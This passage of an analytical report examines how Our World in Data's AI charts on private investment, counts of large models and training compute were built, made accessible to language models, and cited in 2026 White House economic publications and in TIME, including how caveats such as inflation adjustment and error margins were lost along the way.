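The grant entry also mentioned making OWID's research available for large language models. OWID now offers several ways to do this. Our World in Data's *Search API* describes an interface that lets software search charts and articles and filter the charts by country or topic. A separate service, described in Our World in Data's *OWID Search API*, finds data by meaning. It converts a question and the descriptions of OWID's indicators into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the indicators that most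 closely match the question. A user or an AI model can therefore find a dataset without knowing its exact name.

In hidden metadata on the page of the December 2026 article, OWID also instructs AI agents to use a search address instead of crawling the site page by page. The search returns results in Markdown, a plain text format that language models handle easily. Software can download the numbers behind the compute chart from one web address and the explanatory notes from another. A model that fetches only the numbers may repeat an estimate without its error margin, which is one way the inaccurate reproduction that worried Global Change Data Lab could occur.

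Outsiders have also built tools, including Pipeworx's *mcp-owid*, which lets AI agents look up OWID's indicators and download chart data. Its developers describe it as unofficial and independent of OWID. OWID's own tools fit the plan in the grant entry, but the charity's accounts do not show whether the grant paid for any of them.

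## Who has cited the AI pages, and for what

The clearest official uses of OWID's AI charts are in two White House publications from 2026. Both use OWID's private investment figure and its count of large AI models to show that the United States leads the world in AI. TIME magazine published a redrawn version of the training-compute chart. No known record links a decision about AI to any of these charts.

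### OWID's own counts

Global Change Data Lab counted about 6,000 media articles that referred to OWID in 2024 and about 8,000 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of academic publications citing OWID fell from more than 9,200 to more than 8,300, according to Google Scholar. These totals cover every topic on the site, and the charity does not break them down, so they don't show how often people use the AI pages or whether that use is growing.

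The charity's annual reports also list policy documents that used OWID's work. Only one of the seven in the 2025 list is about AI. The others include a World Bank report on standards, an Irish finance ministry report on demographic change and the UK Chief Medical Officer's report on infections, which used OWID's data throughout. The 2024 list also has one report devoted to AI. Neither list includes an AI report from the EU, the UN, the OECD or the UK government. The charity chose these documents as highlights, so they are not a representative sample, but they suggest official readers mostly use OWID for subjects other than AI.

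### Which official reports used the AI charts

Both lists include that year's *Economic Report of the President*, by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, but neither gives the subject of the citation. The 2024 edition's AI chapter, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), has a chart of AI test scores that closely resembles the one in Roser's history of AI. However, the chapter credits other authors for the chart, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the Council used OWID. The 2025 edition (Council of Economic Advisers, 2025) has chapters on health insurance, net-zero emissions, international capital flows and schools, so its citation could easily concern a subject other than AI.

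The AI report on the charity's 2024 list is *Supercharging Research* (2024), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts that advised President Biden. Its explanation of AI and generative AI does not cite OWID. The report also covers climate change, semiconductors and the life sciences, and a citation on one of those subjects would have been enough to put it on the list.

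The AI document in the 2025 list, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), used OWID's AI charts. Global Change Data Lab attributed it to the "President's Council of Advisors on Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence", which mixes up the name of a council and the title of the paper. The charity also wrote that the paper recommends how the US should respond to AI, but it mainly reviews forecasts, data and policies already under way.

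In April 2026 the Council reused most of this paper as a chapter, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026), in that year's *Economic Report*. US law requires the president to send the report to Congress, so the charts now appear in a formal government document. Because the Council was reusing its own work, the two publications are better treated as one choice to use OWID than as two.

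### The investment figure

The Council of Economic Advisers' January paper says that US private-sector AI investment was $94 billion in 2024. It cites OWID for this figure and redraws OWID's chart comparing the US with China, Europe and the world since 2013, to show that AI investment is concentrated in the US. Nine pages later, the paper gives $109 billion for the same country and year, citing Stanford's AI Index, and does not explain the difference.

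The gap comes from OWID's adjustment for inflation. Our World in Data's *Global total private investment in AI* (2025) uses constant 2021 dollars, while Stanford does not adjust for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 16% between 2021 and 2024, and $94 billion multiplied by 1.16 is $109 billion. The Council labelled its version of OWID's chart only "Billions (USD)". Only the source line hints at an adjustment, by listing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US consumer price index. The April chapter kept both figures and still did not mention 2021 dollars.

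OWID's adjustment makes sense for a chart that covers more than a decade, because otherwise some of the growth would only be inflation. But anyone who quotes a single year from the chart needs to say which year's prices it uses. The mistake makes the figure hard to compare with others, though it doesn't change the ranking, since China came second with only $9 billion. Just before this figure, the Council gives $252 billion for global corporate AI investment. Dividing the US figure by that total would give a US share of 37%, but the $252 billion is in current prices and covers a wider category that includes mergers. The right comparison is the world line on OWID's chart.

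The Council also left out a second caveat, OWID's note that the data exclude companies' internal spending, though it kept the note about the $1.5 million funding minimum. It then used Stanford's version of the data to support a statement that America's private companies lead in AI research and development. The data measure how much outside investors put into these companies, which is a poor guide to how much American companies spend on research.

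### The count of large AI models

The Council of Economic Advisers' other OWID chart shows the cumulative number of large AI models by country. In the section on performance, the Council wrote that the US led with 154 systems "of size about equal to GPT-3", a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That was almost half of the world total of 331 in 2024.

This description is misleading. The chart counts every model that took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, so GPT-3 is near the bottom of the range. The largest training run in Samborska's article used 500 times as much compute as the threshold, but it counts the same as a model just above it. The total also includes models released since 2017, although readers could take the sentence to mean 2024 alone.

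A count like this is a weak measure of performance, because a country with 20 mediocre models would rank above one with three of the best in the world. The paper cites a Microsoft report that found the US only 11 months ahead of Israel, the last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200. It also puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74%, compared with its 47% share of large models. The US comes first on all these measures, but by very different margins.

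### How credit and error margins travel

The White House's count of large models came from Epoch AI by way of OWID. Epoch AI estimated how much compute each model took, and OWID charted the data by country. The Council redrew OWID's chart and credited both organisations.

The charts preserved credit for the data better than they conveyed its uncertainty. In September 2025, Our World in Data's main training-compute chart still replaced Epoch AI's error ranges with the phrase "some uncertainty". The Council's chart shows the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold but includes no warning that the figures behind it are estimates.

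Errors in the estimates can change the count by putting a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model at 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, with a possible error of a factor of 10 either way. The chart leaves the model out because the estimate is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is well above it. Other models may be included by mistake. These errors partly cancel out, so the totals of 154 and 331 are probably more reliable than the estimate for any one model, but they are still approximate.

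Crediting both Epoch AI and OWID can also suggest that two independent sources agree, but OWID took its compute estimates from Epoch AI. Will Henshall's training compute chart in TIME had a clearer credit, "Epoch via Our World in Data", and included an error margin.

The White House's April chapter cites the two OWID charts as "2025a" and "2025b", but swaps the labels between the text and the citations under its charts. The two citations for the $94 billion therefore lead to different OWID charts, only one of which is about investment.

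| Chart | Where it appeared | Credit | Caveats that reached the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | White House, January and April 2026 | Quid, Bureau of Labor Statistics and OWID | $1.5 million minimum, but not the use of 2021 dollars or the exclusion of internal spending |
| Number of large AI models | White House, January and April 2026 | Epoch AI and OWID | Compute threshold, but no error margin |
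| Training compute | TIME | Epoch, via OWID | Error of a factor of 2, or 5 for some recent models |

The Council went directly to Epoch AI for its chart of training compute. Eight of the 14 charts in the April chapter credit Epoch AI, and only one of those also credits OWID. Government economists can easily use a specialist database themselves. OWID may be more useful to journalists and general readers, who need a chart that someone has already cleaned up and explained.

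### Figures and charts, but no arguments

In all the confirmed cases, the publication took a figure from OWID or redrew one of its charts. None cites the arguments in OWID's AI articles, such as Roser's case that the biggest changes are still to come.

One passage in the January paper does resemble Samborska's article. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that developers had improved their models not only through scientific breakthroughs but "simply by throwing more resources at the problem", and Samborska's subtitle made a similar contrast between larger systems and breakthroughs. The Council cites no source for the point, which was already a common view among AI researchers and could have come from many other sources.

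Two years earlier, in its 2024 chapter, the Council had instead emphasized diminishing returns, meaning that each addition of data or computing power improves a model less than the one before. It expected the speed of progress to depend heavily on innovations. The change in emphasis cannot be attributed to OWID's articles. Samborska's appeared between the two publications, but the administration also changed in that time, and the Council's membership changes with the president.

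The January paper also cites an OWID article that isn't about AI, Ritchie's piece on the many poorer countries that skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. The Council suggests that people in these countries might similarly use AI mainly through smartphones, since unreliable electricity could make data centres hard to run. A search for OWID's name in documents about AI would count this as a third citation, which is another reason to check what each citation supports.

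### Citation and influence

A citation shows that someone found a chart, thought it reliable enough to use and expected readers to accept it. But the chart had influence only if someone decided differently because of it, or at least sooner or with more confidence.

OWID is unlikely to have influenced the main policies in the White House publications. The April chapter describes a tax law, signed by President Trump on 4 July 2025, that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment at once. It also describes an order of 23 July to speed up permits for data centres and another of 11 December to reduce barriers at the state level. All three came before the January paper, so the paper cannot have prompted them. Officials might have seen OWID's charts earlier on the website, but there is no evidence that they did or that it affected the policies.

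OWID made the data easier to find and chart, but the Council could have made the same case without it, with slightly more work. The Council already had Stanford's investment figure, which puts the US just as far ahead of other countries, and was using Epoch AI's database for several other charts. Without OWID, it might even have avoided the confusion over 2021 dollars.

The case for influence on future decisions is stronger. The White House presents its policies as ways to improve America's position on indicators of investment, performance and adoption. If officials later judge those policies by the same indicators, the choice of chart could affect what they try to achieve. For example, a government that wants a higher count of large models might subsidise many middling ones, while one that looks at the best models would concentrate its money on a few developers. But the Council chose the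 indicators, and OWID supplied only two of the 14 charts.

Stronger evidence of influence would be an official memo that cites an OWID chart as a reason for a decision, or a draft policy that changed after someone pointed out the chart. Citation counts can also miss influence. For example, a minister who saw the compute chart in a magazine might take AI more seriously without ever citing it.
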